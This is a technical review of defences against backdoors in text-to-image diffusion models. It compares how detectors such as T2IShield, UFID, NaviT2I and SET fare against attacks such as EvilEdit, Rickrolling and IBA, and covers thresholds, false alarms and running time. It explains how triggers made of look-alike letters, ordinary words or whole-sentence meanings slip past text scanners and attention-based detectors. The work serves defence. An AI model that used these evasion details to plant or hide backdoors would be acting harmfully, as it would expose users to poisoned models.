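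A detector can achieve a low attack success rate by blocking many prompts. A blocked prompt presumably counts as a failed attack, so a detector that blocked everything would score 0%. Chew and colleagues give no false-positive rates, and in *BlackMirror*'s tests UFID flagged almost half of the clean prompts. PEPPER could cause UFID to flag even more of them, because adding "Iron Man" to a long, detailed caption may change the picture less than adding it to a short one, and UFID treats similar pictures as a sign of a backdoor.

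Chew and colleagues report that PEPPER and UFID together reduced the success rate of every attack on short prompts to zero, which is true when GPT-4o judges the images. When CLIP judges them, EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" still succeeded 30% of the time and VillanDiffusion's "[V]" 12%. The gap is wider for UFID alone, where the success rate for "beautiful cat" is 99% when judged by CLIP and 11% when judged by GPT-4o.

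Chew and colleagues checked both judges against three human annotators. On 200 pictures made with PEPPER, CLIP agreed with the annotators' majority 99% of the time and GPT-4o 98.5%. But these were long-prompt pictures, of which only about one in eight contained the target by CLIP's count, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the annotators almost 90% of the time. The check also didn't cover the UFID tests, where the two judges disagree.

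### Scanning for odd text

A scanner that reads only the prompt is attractive because it needs neither the image model nor a finished picture. Such a scanner usually looks for words that don't fit. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this approach relies on trigger-bearing text having a higher perplexity than normal text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next word is the same as in a choice among 50 equally likely words.

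ONION, a filter designed for text backdoors, removes one token at a time and calculates

sᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full prompt and pᵢ is the perplexity without token i. It deletes the token if sᵢ is above a threshold. Suppose "mignneko blonde man near the beach" has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 150 without "mignneko". The score is 250, so the word looks suspicious. If "a cool man near the beach" has a perplexity of 60 with "cool" and 62 without it, the score is −2 and the word passes.

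*TrapVLA* (2026) tested ONION on instructions for robots, with triggers written to sound natural. At the default threshold of 0, ONION detected 4 of 148 trigger-bearing instructions and didn't completely remove the trigger from any of them. A threshold of −5 raised detection to 56.8%, but ONION then altered 35 of the 37 clean instructions. A negative threshold makes the filter delete words even when removing them makes the sentence less natural, which is true of most ordinary words. A fluent trigger poses the same problem in image prompts, although they differ from robot instructions.

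*Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe et al., May 2026) tested four ready-made scanners on prompts for unified autoregressive models. These models use one network to produce text and pieces of a picture in sequence, instead of denoising. The difference doesn't affect the scanners, because they don't use the image model.

One kind of trigger replaced every Latin o with a Greek omicron. The others were the ordinary words "freedom", "proud", "tasty", "cool" and "smart". For each trigger, Braun and colleagues used 100 clean and 100 trigger-bearing prompts.

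| Scanner | What it looks for | Look-alike letters | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Attempts to override a model's instructions | Almost none | Almost none |
| LLM Guard PromptInjection | Attempts to override a model's instructions | Almost none | Almost none |
| InvisibleText | Invisible or unassigned characters | 0% | 0% |
| Gibberish classifier | Nonsense text | 70% | 4% to 6% |

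The first two scanners check for other things, such as a prompt that tells a model to ignore its instructions. InvisibleText misses the omicron because the omicron is a normal, visible letter. InvisibleText should catch BadT2I's zero-width space, which Unicode classes as a formatting character, but Braun and colleagues didn't test that trigger.

The gibberish classifier flagged none of the 100 clean prompts, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The prompts came from the researchers' own training set, and real users often write strings of keywords that look more like nonsense. The 70% may be optimistic too, because replacing every o disrupts the text more than Rickrolling's single swapped letter.

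A rule that flags words mixing alphabets would probably catch look-alike letters better than the classifier, but it would detect unusual characters whether or not the model had a backdoor. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) examined how one such letter can shift pictures toward the culture associated with its script in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, even though no one had planted a backdoor. A user may also have copied the letter by accident, so replacing it is often better than blocking the prompt.

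### Ordinary words as triggers

Suppose two services offer the same image model, but one copy has EvilEdit's backdoor for "beautiful cat". If a user of each service types "a photo of a beautiful cat", a scanner that reads only text must give both prompts the same verdict. Flagging them raises a false alarm at the clean service, while passing them misses the trigger at the other. A better language model wouldn't help, because the difference is in the image model's weights.

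Text scanners can catch triggers made of unusual text because such text is rare in clean prompts, so flagging it causes few false alarms. Struppek and colleagues point out that almost any character or token can serve as a trigger, and an attacker loses little effectiveness by choosing a common one. In Braun and colleagues' main experiments, ordinary-word triggers worked 52.5% of the time on average, compared with 57.8% for look-alike letters.

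Text matching becomes useful once a defender knows the trigger. If GrainPS or NDDL identifies "beautiful cat" in one prompt, a simple filter can check every later prompt for the phrase with almost no computation. But the filter would have to match more than the exact words, since "pretty neko" also produced the zebra.

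## How far detection depends on the attack and the model

A text filter stops only known triggers, so a detector has to catch new ones without knowing the attack. Researchers who test other people's detectors provide useful evidence of how well they do this, because these researchers did not choose the settings to suit particular backdoors. They usually have a rival detector to promote, but at least three teams have tested the same older methods.

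Zhai and colleagues compared T2IShield and UFID with NaviT2I. Wang and colleagues compared them with DAA, and Li and colleagues compared all of these with SET. The table gives the AUROCs in percent. Its figures from the NaviT2I study are for the Rickrolling backdoor that replaces the whole image, VillanDiffusion with the trigger "kitty", and BadT2I with a zero-width space as the trigger.

| Attack | Study | T2IShield, distance | T2IShield, covariance | UFID | NaviT2I |
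|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | NaviT2I | 95.4 | 94.1 | 72.9 | 99.9 |
| | DAA | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.3 | – |
| | SET | 99.9 | 99.9 | 37.4 | 99.9 |
| VillanDiffusion | NaviT2I | 84.8 | 92.6 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| | DAA | 88.9 | 95.8 | 99.4 | – |
| | SET | 73.3 | 96.1 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| BadT2I | NaviT2I | 51.2 | 62.1 | 47.6 | 97.0 |
| | DAA | 59.9 | 50.3 | 70.1 | – |
| | SET | 72.3 | 99.8 | 28.7 | 99.9 |
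| EvilEdit | NaviT2I | 51.2 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 85.5 |
| | DAA | 57.1 | 64.5 | 53.1 | – |
| | SET | 36.3 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| IBA | DAA | 94.1 | 81.5 | 65.6 | – |
| | SET | 40.9 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 54.9 |

The studies report similar results for VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit. On VillanDiffusion, UFID and T2IShield's covariance test score above 92% throughout the table, and T2IShield's distance test does reasonably well. On EvilEdit, all three score between 36% and 65%, close to or worse than guessing. Both T2IShield tests do very well on Rickrolling.

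This would follow from trigger dominance, since VillanDiffusion and this version of Rickrolling replace the whole picture, while EvilEdit swaps one object. Chew and colleagues likewise describe UFID as effective against attacks that replace the whole image and less effective against those that change only part of it.

In the NDDL study, Li and colleagues (a different team from SET's) report nearly the same AUROC for T2IShield on EvilEdit (85.8%) and Rickrolling (86.1%). The other three studies all found a gap of at least 35 points between those two attacks, so it is hard to see how T2IShield could do equally well on both.

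Elsewhere in the table, the differences between studies are too large to be chance. UFID scores 98.3%, 72.9% or 37.4% on Rickrolling, depending on the study. The covariance test scores 50.3%, 62.1% or 99.8% on BadT2I, and 81.5% or 5.5% on IBA.

Similar averages can hide large differences on individual attacks. DAA-S had an average AUROC of 87.7% in its designers' tests and 86.0% in the SET study. From the first study to the second, its AUROC rose from 61.3% to 97.3% on BadT2I, but fell from 99.5% to 82.0% on VillanDiffusion and from 97.5% to 78.3% on IBA.

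### What could explain the conflicts

All three studies used Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the base model can't be the cause. They differ in several other ways:

| | NaviT2I study | DAA study | SET study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts | Captions from the same pool as the trigger-bearing ones | The trigger-bearing prompts without their triggers | Random captions, even for EvilEdit |
| BadT2I target | Patch | Swap between similar objects | Not stated |
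| Failed attacks | Removed for EvilEdit and personalization | Removed for every attack | No removal mentioned |
| UFID images per prompt | 4 | 15 | Not stated |

The best-supported explanation for these differences in detection is the attack's target, meaning what it changes in the image. One study uses "BadT2I" for an attack that adds a patch, and another uses it for one that swaps objects, such as tiger for zebra, so those two rows are results for different attacks. Within the NaviT2I study, the distance test's AUROC is 95.4% when Rickrolling replaces the whole picture and 50.3% when it changes only the style. Both results come from the same detector and caption source, but the look-alike characters were different.

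*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* offers a cleaner comparison because it varied the target of a single attack. The covariance test caught 2.0% of the trigger-bearing prompts when the target contained several related things, but 98.0% when it was a single object. According to the paper, several objects spread attention out, which makes the maps less alike. Accuracy with the single-object target was only 88.0%, however, because the test also flagged clean prompts (about 22% of them, if half the prompts were clean).

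The covariance test's 99.8% on BadT2I in the SET study is still hard to explain. NaviT2I, DAA-S and SET also scored above 97% on that backdoor, and a mistake in running the covariance test would not have raised their scores, so the backdoor was probably easy for white-box detectors in general. In the semantic-level tests, the covariance test caught only 7.4% of BadT2I's prompts, barely more than the 5.4% it flagged on an untampered model. That result is closer to those of the other two studies.

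Removing failed attacks can also raise a score. Suppose a failed trigger leaves no trace, so a detector can only guess and has an AUROC of 50% on those prompts. If NaviT2I scores 85.5% on EvilEdit triggers that work and a fifth of the triggers fail, its overall AUROC is

0.8 × 85.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 78.4%

EvilEdit failed about that often in Wang and colleagues' experiments. If it failed as often in the SET study, failed attacks would account for about half of NaviT2I's drop from 85.5% to 70.8%. This is only an estimate, because a failed trigger may still leave some trace.

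Failed triggers can't explain UFID's results on Rickrolling. More than half of the triggers would have to fail to lower the AUROC from 98.3% to 72.9%, but the semantic-level paper measured a 97.6% success rate for this attack. Under the same assumption, no number of failures could push the AUROC below 50%.

The number of images may explain part of the difference, since an average over 15 images is steadier than an average over four. But in the NaviT2I paper's tests, UFID scored between 84.7% and 99.9% on VillanDiffusion with four images, so it can work well with few images when the trigger is strong.

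The 37.4% may be due to UFID's added phrases sometimes disabling the trigger. Some of the pictures would then show the target and others what the user requested, and such a set can be more varied than one from a clean prompt. Counting the pictures that show the target would be an easy way to check this inference.

The choice of clean prompts probably affected the EvilEdit results. In the SET study, where only the trigger-bearing captions had to mention a cat, the distance test scored 36.3%, so the trigger-bearing captions usually looked less suspicious than the clean ones. This may be due more to how the model draws cats than to the backdoor. In the other two studies, the clean prompts described the same subjects as the trigger-bearing ones, and the distance test scored 51.2% and 57.1%.

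Results vary somewhat even when one team runs all the tests. The NaviT2I paper also reports its experiments repeated with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and captions from Flickr. UFID's AUROC on the style version of Rickrolling fell from 69.1% to 44.7%, and the covariance test's AUROC on BadT2I's sentence trigger fell from 70.7% to 50.9%. Of the other 30 figures, only one changed by more than ten points. A gap of five or ten points between studies may therefore mean little, but a gap of 50 or more needs another explanation.

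### Scores that point the wrong way

The covariance test's AUROC of 5.5% on IBA means that it ranked the clean prompt as more suspicious in 94.5% of pairs of clean and trigger-bearing prompts. The attention maps therefore contained a strong signal, nearly as strong as for VillanDiffusion, but the difference between clean and trigger-bearing prompts was the reverse of the one the test is designed to detect.

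The covariance test learned its weights from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, whose triggers make the maps more alike, and it applies the same weights to every later prompt. IBA trains its backdoor to avoid this similarity. In the SET study, that training may have overcorrected, making the maps of trigger-bearing prompts more varied than those of clean ones.

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives some support for this explanation. In its main experiments, the covariance test flagged only 0.2% of IBA's prompts, compared with 5.4% of prompts on an untampered model, but it flagged 93.5% when IBA's target was a single object. The direction of the signal may therefore depend on the target as well as the attack, which could be why Wang and colleagues' IBA backdoors gave an AUROC of 81.5%.

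Suppose clean prompts score between 40 and 60, Rickrolling prompts between 80 and 90, and IBA prompts between 10 and 20. A detector that flags only scores above 65 catches Rickrolling but misses IBA, and one that flags only scores below 35 does the reverse. Flagging both ranges catches both attacks, and SET's sphere does something similar in more dimensions. However, unusual clean prompts that score in either range will cause false alarms.

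Reversing the covariance test's ranking for IBA would raise the test's average in the SET study from 69.3% to 87.1%, slightly above DAA-S's. But the defender would have to know which attack was present, because the same reversal would ruin the test's almost perfect result on Rickrolling.

UFID's AUROC of 13.7% on IBA probably has a simpler cause. The added phrases usually disable IBA's trigger, so only the picture from the original prompt shows the target. That one mismatched picture makes the set less alike than a set from a clean prompt.

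This effect should be weaker when UFID generates more pictures. With four pictures, the original belongs to three of the six pairs, but with 15 it belongs to only 14 of the 105. This may be why Wang and colleagues, who used 15 pictures, found no reversal.

How trigger-bearing prompts differ from clean ones can change sharply between attacks. The NaviT2I paper tested BadActs, a detector for backdoored text classifiers, on text-to-image models, where it scored 97.4% on VillanDiffusion but 2.0% on BadT2I. BadActs looks for unusual activations, but BadT2I's trigger-bearing prompts produced more tightly clustered activations than clean prompts did.

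### Triggers spread over a sentence

Zhai and colleagues considered whether an attacker could evade NaviT2I with an implicit trigger. They ruled out a trigger based on sentence structure because few captions in image datasets have the necessary structures. Instead, they used BadT2I's method to train a backdoor that should respond to prompts written in the style of the Bible.

It worked on only 28.5% of those prompts and also fired on 16.3% of clean ones, so they did not count it as a successful attack or report an AUROC for NaviT2I. They suggested a UNet may capture features such as style poorly because it receives text through simple cross-attention layers.

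IBA doesn't contradict this suggestion, because it alters the text encoder and not the UNet. But it shows that an attacker can build an implicit trigger that NaviT2I detects poorly. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 54.9% for NaviT2I on IBA, little better than guessing.

Zhai and colleagues' failure with Bible-style prompts seems to reflect the trigger or training method they chose, not a general limit of UNets. The semantic-level attack is a counterexample to such a limit, because it changes only the denoising network, uses the meaning of a whole prompt as its trigger, and succeeded on every prompt in the main test. The network may not need to recognise the meaning itself, since an ordinary text encoder already gives sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings.

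NaviT2I flagged 12.0% of the prompts with this trigger, compared with 9.8% of prompts on an untampered model. UFID flagged 20.1% and 18.7%, respectively. Neither detector did much better than flagging prompts at random.

Another result helps explain why NaviT2I fails here. The trigger's meaning combines a subject, an action, an object and a scene. When one of these was missing, the backdoor fired on only 3% to 18% of prompts in Stable Diffusion v1.5. Masking a word from any of the four can therefore have a large effect, so no single word stands out.

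In the same tests, NaviT2I flagged 83.0% of the trigger-bearing prompts for IBA, but it may also have flagged many clean ones. In the version with a single-object target, it flagged 76.8% of the trigger-bearing prompts and had an accuracy of only 46.3%. If half the prompts were clean, it must have flagged about 84% of those as well.

IBA's damage to ordinary images could be responsible. The CLIP score for agreement between clean prompts and their images was 15.9 in the IBA model, compared with 26.4 in the untampered one. If clean prompts also produce abnormal activations, those activations indicate a problem with the model, but NaviT2I can't use them to identify which prompts contain the trigger. This explanation would also fit the AUROC of 54.9% in the SET study.

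In the SET study, SET and DAA-S were the best detectors on IBA. NDDL scored high in its tests, but none of the five attacks used an implicit trigger, so we can't infer from those scores how well it would do on IBA.

### Other image models

Some detectors must be redesigned to work on another type of model. Zhai and colleagues could not apply T2IShield to Stable Diffusion 3.5 because T2IShield needs a UNet's cross-attention maps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a diffusion transformer that processes text and image together in joint attention layers.

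NDDL also uses attention, and it was adapted by recording the joint attention weights. T2IShield could probably be adapted in a similar way, but each image region would then divide its attention between the words and the other regions, so the old threshold and learned weights would no longer be reliable.

Zhai and colleagues tested the other two detectors on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with two versions of Rickrolling:

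| Target | NaviT2I AUROC | NaviT2I accuracy | UFID AUROC | UFID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.9% | 88.7% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Style | 82.8% | 74.3% | 54.5% | 51.0% |

NaviT2I did as well as before on the whole-image version but lost 17 points on the style version. UFID fell to chance on both. Zhai and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 is sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so its images vary even when the prompt contains a trigger.

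The model's three text encoders may contribute to this. If an attacker alters only one, the other two still encode the user's request, and the trigger may no longer dominate. Zhai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In the NDDL study, Li and colleagues tested Rickrolling on two UNet models and on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer. They also tested a second diffusion transformer, PixArt-α, apparently with the same attack. The table gives the AUROCs in percent.

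| Model | Denoising network | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | UNet | 61.7 | 86.1 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| SDXL | UNet | 56.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 97.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | DiT | 40.1 | – | 82.5 | 92.7 |
| PixArt-α | DiT | 50.6 | – | 87.0 | 91.7 |

UFID again does no better than chance on the transformers. NaviT2I's 82.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is close to Zhai and colleagues' result for the style version and far below the one for the whole-image version. The NDDL study doesn't report which target it used, so it's unclear whether the two studies conflict.

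NDDL loses about six points on the transformers. It also recovers the whole trigger less often, in 87.5% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 compared with 96.0% on v1.5. NaviT2I's figure falls further, from 93.3% to 75.5%.

On SDXL, NDDL's AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.0% on all five attacks, within about one point of its results on v1.5. The other detectors did worse on SDXL than on v1.5, especially against STEBA, where NaviT2I fell from 80.4% to 71.6% and STEDF from 89.6% to 83.1%.

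These results are evidence that NDDL works on several architectures. But it learns a new baseline from clean prompts on each model, so a defender who changes models has to retrain the detector.

The tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 also omit an important kind of attack, backdoors planted in the transformer itself, because Rickrolling alters a text encoder instead. The TNC study planted two backdoors in a diffusion transformer, Stable Diffusion 3, but both added a patch. On a UNet, TNC detected patches much better than object swaps, so the patch results are a poor guide to how well it would detect an object swap planted in a transformer.

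## False alarms, thresholds and running time

Most of the comparisons so far use AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A service that checks prompts has to choose one, and that choice determines how many triggers it catches and how many ordinary users it turns away. The check also has to be fast enough that people will wait for it.

### Good rankings with bad thresholds

In their DAA study, Wang and colleagues ran T2IShield's distance test on IBA and got an AUROC of 94.1% but an F1 of only 0.7%. Half the prompts contained triggers, so an F1 that low means the test detected fewer than 1% of the trigger-bearing prompts.

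The distance test measures how much the words' attention maps differ and flags a prompt if the result, F, is below 2.5. Suppose three IBA prompts have F values of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.1, and three clean prompts have 3.3, 3.6 and 4.0. Every IBA prompt scores lower than every clean one, but the test flags none of them because all the values are above 2.5. A threshold of 3.2 would catch all three IBA prompts with no false alarms, but a defender who has never seen an IBA prompt can't know to set it there.

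Other detectors have the same problem to different degrees:

| Detector | Attack | Study | AUROC | Result at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, distance | IBA | DAA | 94.1% | F1 of 0.7% |
| T2IShield, covariance | IBA | DAA | 81.5% | F1 of 0% |
| UFID | VillanDiffusion | DAA | 99.4% | F1 of 65.7% |
| SET | IBA | SET | 92.9% | Accuracy of 64.9% |
| T2IShield, distance | Rickrolling | SET | 99.9% | Accuracy of 85.7% |
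| NaviT2I | Rickrolling, whole image | NaviT2I | 99.9% | Accuracy of 91.2% |

In the DAA study, UFID had a poor F1 on VillanDiffusion. Its AUROC was almost the same as in the SET study, where Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.9% and an accuracy of 99.8%. UFID's ranking of the prompts was excellent in both studies, so the poor F1 must come from the threshold. Wang and colleagues had set the threshold at a similarity of 0.776, using 3,000 clean prompts from DiffusionDB. In *BlackMirror*'s measurements, the pictures from clean prompts had average similarities of about 0.80 and 0.82 in two of the backdoored models, so that threshold would probably have flagged most of those prompts.

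SET's accuracy on IBA needs some interpretation. With equal numbers of clean and trigger-bearing prompts,

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

An accuracy of 64.9% therefore means that recall was about 30 percentage points higher than the false-positive rate. SET could have caught 35% of the triggers and flagged 5% of the clean prompts, or caught 95% and flagged 65%. The first is more likely, because SET's accuracy on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I was at least 96.9%, which is possible only if it flagged no more than 6.2% of the clean prompts. If its false-positive rate on IBA was similar, it missed about two-thirds of the triggers.

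### What each threshold requires

| Detector | Prompts used to set the threshold | Prompts it flags |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, distance | 3,000 clean and 3,000 trigger-bearing | F below 2.5 |
| T2IShield, covariance | The same | Learned score on the trigger-bearing side |
| DAA | Clean and trigger-bearing, from five attacks | Score at or below a fixed value |
| UFID | 20 clean | Similarity above the highest clean average |
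| NaviT2I | Clean only | Score above the clean mean plus 1.2 standard deviations |
| SET | 1,000 clean | Outside a sphere fitted around clean prompts |
| NDDL | Clean only | Score above the clean mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation |

Zhai and colleagues object that T2IShield's method unrealistically assumes the defender already knows the type of backdoor. Fitting on equal numbers of clean and trigger-bearing prompts also has the drawback that flagging 1% of clean prompts counts about as much as missing 1% of trigger-bearing ones. When triggers are rare, 1% of clean prompts is a far larger number.

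A threshold based on clean prompts controls the false-positive rate directly, as long as future clean prompts resemble the sample. The simplest rule is to set the threshold at the highest score among n clean prompts. The next clean prompt then has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it, because each of the n + 1 prompts is equally likely to have the highest score. With 20 prompts, the expected false-positive rate is about 5%. Reducing it to 0.1% requires 999 clean prompts.

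The calculation doesn't apply to UFID, whose 20 values come from unrelated prompts rather than variations on one prompt. UFID's false-positive rate is usually well above 5%. Guan and colleagues also found that UFID did slightly worse when the clean sample became very large. They suggest that the extra prompts add noise.

For NaviT2I, Zhai and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the clean scores and set the threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores are normal, 11.5% of clean prompts exceed it. They chose 1.2 because it gave the highest average accuracy on the backdoors in their tests, so known attacks influenced this threshold too. Raising the multiplier to 1.5 increased accuracy on whole-image Rickrolling from 91.2% to 93.5%, but reduced it on EvilEdit from 71.7% to 66.8%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, which were most of the errors on Rickrolling, but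 on EvilEdit it mostly causes more misses.

A defender who wants far fewer false alarms could raise the multiplier further, but assuming a normal distribution may then underestimate how many remain. Under a normal distribution, 0.1% of prompts score more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail of high values, 1.7% do. At 1.2 standard deviations, the two hardly differ (11.5% and 11.1%). NaviT2I's score divides a prompt's highest value by an average of its lower ones, so a long tail is plausible. Counting how many clean prompts exceed a proposed threshold is safer than assuming a distribution, but measuring a very low rate this way takes thousands of prompts.

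### How many alarms are false

Many of the studies don't report a false-positive rate, but precision and recall imply one. If the test contains equal numbers of clean and trigger-bearing prompts,

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The false-alarm rate of T2IShield's distance test works out to 0.978 × 0.075 / 0.925, or about 8%, on Rickrolling and 49% on VillanDiffusion. The covariance test's rates are 3% and 23%. These figures assume that the clean prompts were split equally between the attacks, because Wang and colleagues report only the totals of 3,000 clean and 3,000 trigger-bearing prompts. The same formula gives UFID rates of 8% to 28% in its designers' tests.

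The gap between 8% and 49% is surprising because clean prompts contain no trigger, so the two sets of backdoored models must process them differently. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues trained the VillanDiffusion backdoors on captioned pictures of celebrity faces, which could have made the attention maps for other subjects more alike. A threshold of 2.5 is tolerable for the models with the 8% rate but unusable for those with the 49% rate.

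Other teams have measured some false-positive rates directly. The last column of the next table comes from *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which ran detectors on a model without a backdoor.

| Detector | Liu and Zhang | *BlackMirror* | Untampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 10.3% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| SET | 8.4% | – | – |
| GrainPS | 11.1% | 8.1% | – |
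| T2IShield | – | 45.3% | 5.4% (covariance) |
| UFID | – | 48.8% | 18.7% |
| BlackMirror | – | 15.1% | – |

NaviT2I's three rates are close to one another and to the predicted 11.5%. The GrainPS figure in the *BlackMirror* column is probably not a new measurement, because the precision and recall listed with it match those in GrainPS's own study. *BlackMirror* says its false-positive rate is below 5% for attacks that replace an object, but its results table gives 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit.

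Whether a false-alarm rate of about 10% is acceptable depends on how rare triggers are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, 10 of which contain a trigger, and its detector catches 9 of those 10.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 4,895 | 0.2% |
| 11.5% | 1,149 | 0.8% |
| 8% | 799 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |

At a false-alarm rate of 11.5%, the service rejects about one in nine ordinary requests, and only one alarm in 129 is real. If half the prompts contained triggers, as in most of the experiments, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

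Nobody knows what share of prompts contain a trigger, but it should be much higher when the trigger is a phrase like "beautiful cat" than when it is a Cyrillic o. If the downloaded model has no backdoor, every alarm is false.

In this example, half the alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. A detector with a high AUROC may still catch no triggers at a rate that low. If 1% of clean prompts score higher than every trigger-bearing prompt and the other 99% score lower, the AUROC is 99%. But any threshold that catches even one trigger also flags at least 1% of clean prompts, or about 100 here.

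Recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate would be a more useful figure. Gao and colleagues reported it at a rate of 1% for STRIP, their detector for image classifiers, but the main results for T2IShield, UFID, DAA, NaviT2I, SET and BlackMirror don't include it. Their tests would also need many more clean prompts to measure it. With 500 clean prompts, a detector whose true false-positive rate is 0.1% would average 0.5 false alarms, and even no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of 0.6%. *BlackMirror*'s rate of 0% on the personalization backdoor appears to come from only 27 clean prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 10%.

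### Checking flagged prompts again

A service can run a slower second check on flagged prompts and block only those that fail both checks. If the second check clears 90% of the clean prompts that reach it and still flags 90% of the trigger-bearing ones, the 1,149 false alarms fall to 115 and the 9 real ones to about 8, so roughly one in 15 of the remaining alarms is real.

BlackMirror's second stage does this within a single detector, and T2IShield's trigger search can do it for prompts that either of its tests has flagged.

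T2IShield's running time depends on how many prompts its first check flags. On an RTX 3080 graphics card, generating a picture took 14.0 seconds, and searching a flagged prompt for its trigger took 39.4 seconds. If the first check flags 8% of clean prompts, the Rickrolling figure, the searches add about 3 seconds per prompt when averaged over all traffic. If it flags 49%, the VillanDiffusion figure, they add about 19 seconds, which is longer than generating the picture takes. Wang and colleagues say that the total time stays under control because detection leaves only a small subset to search, but this is true only of the Rickrolling figure.

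Detectors that use different kinds of evidence may work better together. NaviT2I could screen every prompt, and BlackMirror could then examine the pictures from the flagged ones. If their errors were independent, the combined false-positive rate would be 11.5% × 15.1%, or 1.7%, about 170 false alarms in 10,000 prompts. BlackMirror needs five extra pictures per check, but it would run on only about 1,160 of the 10,000 prompts, so the average would be 0.6 extra pictures per prompt. The errors may not be independent, however, because an unusual word could both disturb the model's activations and produce an odd picture, making the same clean prompt fail both checks.

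The second check also becomes less necessary once it has confirmed a trigger, because the defender can then filter that trigger with little computation or remove it from the model. Refact, T2IShield's preferred editing method, took about a minute.

### Comparing running times

Zhai and colleagues timed several detectors on an RTX 3090, and Wang and colleagues timed several on a faster RTX 4090. Both groups used 100 prompts and 50 denoising steps per image.

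| Detector | Steps, RTX 3090 | Seconds, RTX 3090 | Steps, RTX 4090 | Seconds, RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, distance | 50 | 7.4 | 50 | 3.2 |
| T2IShield, covariance | 50 | 7.5 | 50 | 3.2 |
| UFID | 200 | 33.0 | 750 | 47.2 |
| NaviT2I | About 7 | 1.2 | – | – |
| DAA-I | – | – | 5 | 0.3 |
| DAA-S | – | – | 6 | 0.4 |

UFID's running times differ because Zhai and colleagues generated 4 images per prompt, while Wang and colleagues generated 15. Guan and colleagues use 5 images by default, which would take 250 steps.

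Denoising takes almost all the running time. Running time divided by the number of steps is 0.15 to 0.18 seconds on the RTX 3090 and slightly over 0.06 seconds on the RTX 4090, whichever detector is running. On the RTX 4090, the detectors' own calculations took only 0.09 milliseconds for the distance test, 39 milliseconds for DAA-S and 102 milliseconds for UFID.

Comparing step counts is therefore fairer than comparing times from different studies. On the RTX 4090, NaviT2I's seven steps should take about 0.45 seconds, nearly the same as DAA-S, although the reported times make DAA look three or four times as fast.

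Even the number of steps can overstate the work a detector adds, because some steps make the picture the user asked for. T2IShield's 50 steps produce that picture, so checking a clean prompt adds only a few milliseconds. The next table separates the work of making the picture from the work added by checking, assuming 50 steps per picture and a prompt with six words that aren't stopwords.

| Detector | Steps before a verdict | Extra steps for a prompt that passes | Can stop before the picture is finished |
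|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 50 | 0 | No |
| DAA | 5 or 6 | 0 | Yes |
| TNC | Up to 31 | 0 | Yes |
| NaviT2I | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| SET | 30 | 25 | Yes |
| UFID | 250 | 200 | No |
| BlackMirror | 300 | 250 | No |

Li and colleagues give no running time for SET, so its figures are calculated from its settings of one normal run and five scaled runs, with five steps each. The figures for NaviT2I and SET are also based on the assumption that the service keeps the steps from the normal run and continues from there if the prompt passes.

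When triggers are rare, stopping early saves little computation. Stopping 9 pictures out of 10,000 after six steps saves 396 of 500,000 steps. Stopping early is still useful because the model never finishes the attacker's picture and a refused user gets an answer sooner.

Guan and colleagues say that UFID only slightly increases the running time of Stable Diffusion, which is hard to reconcile with 33 or 47 seconds. They mention that modern samplers often need only about 25 steps. They also ran their experiments on a server with four A100s, which are much larger processors. Such a server can generate several pictures at once, so a single user may hardly notice the delay. But five pictures still require five times the computation, which a busy service would have to pay for.

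*BlackMirror* argues that its method takes about as long as UFID or less, because it replaces UFID's comparisons between pictures with a few questions to a vision-language model. It verifies an average of only 3.14 suspicious departures per prompt. But the comparisons were a small part of UFID's running time. They took about a tenth of a second for 15 pictures, and a vision-language model with seven billion parameters probably takes longer.

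### Long prompts and fast models

NaviT2I needs one step for the original prompt and another for every word that isn't a stopword. Captions in MS-COCO have about six such words on average. Stable Diffusion accepts up to 77 tokens, including the start and end markers, so the worst case is 76 steps. Zhai and colleagues describe this as comparable to generating one picture and consider such prompts unrealistic, but many users write long lists of keywords with few stopwords. A prompt with 40 keywords needs 41 steps, or about 2.6 seconds on the RTX 4090. The masked copies don't depend on each other, so a defender could process them together to save time, but this takes more memory.

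The number of steps that DAA, SET and UFID take doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The number of steps the model needs to make an image does matter, and some newer models need only about four. The table gives the steps each detector needs to classify a prompt as a share of the steps needed to make one image.

| Detector | 50-step picture | 25-step picture | 4-step picture |
|---|---|---|---|
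| DAA-S | 12% | 24% | Too few steps |
| NaviT2I, short prompt | 14% | 28% | 175% |
| SET | 60% | 120% | 600% |
| UFID | 500% | 500% | 500% |

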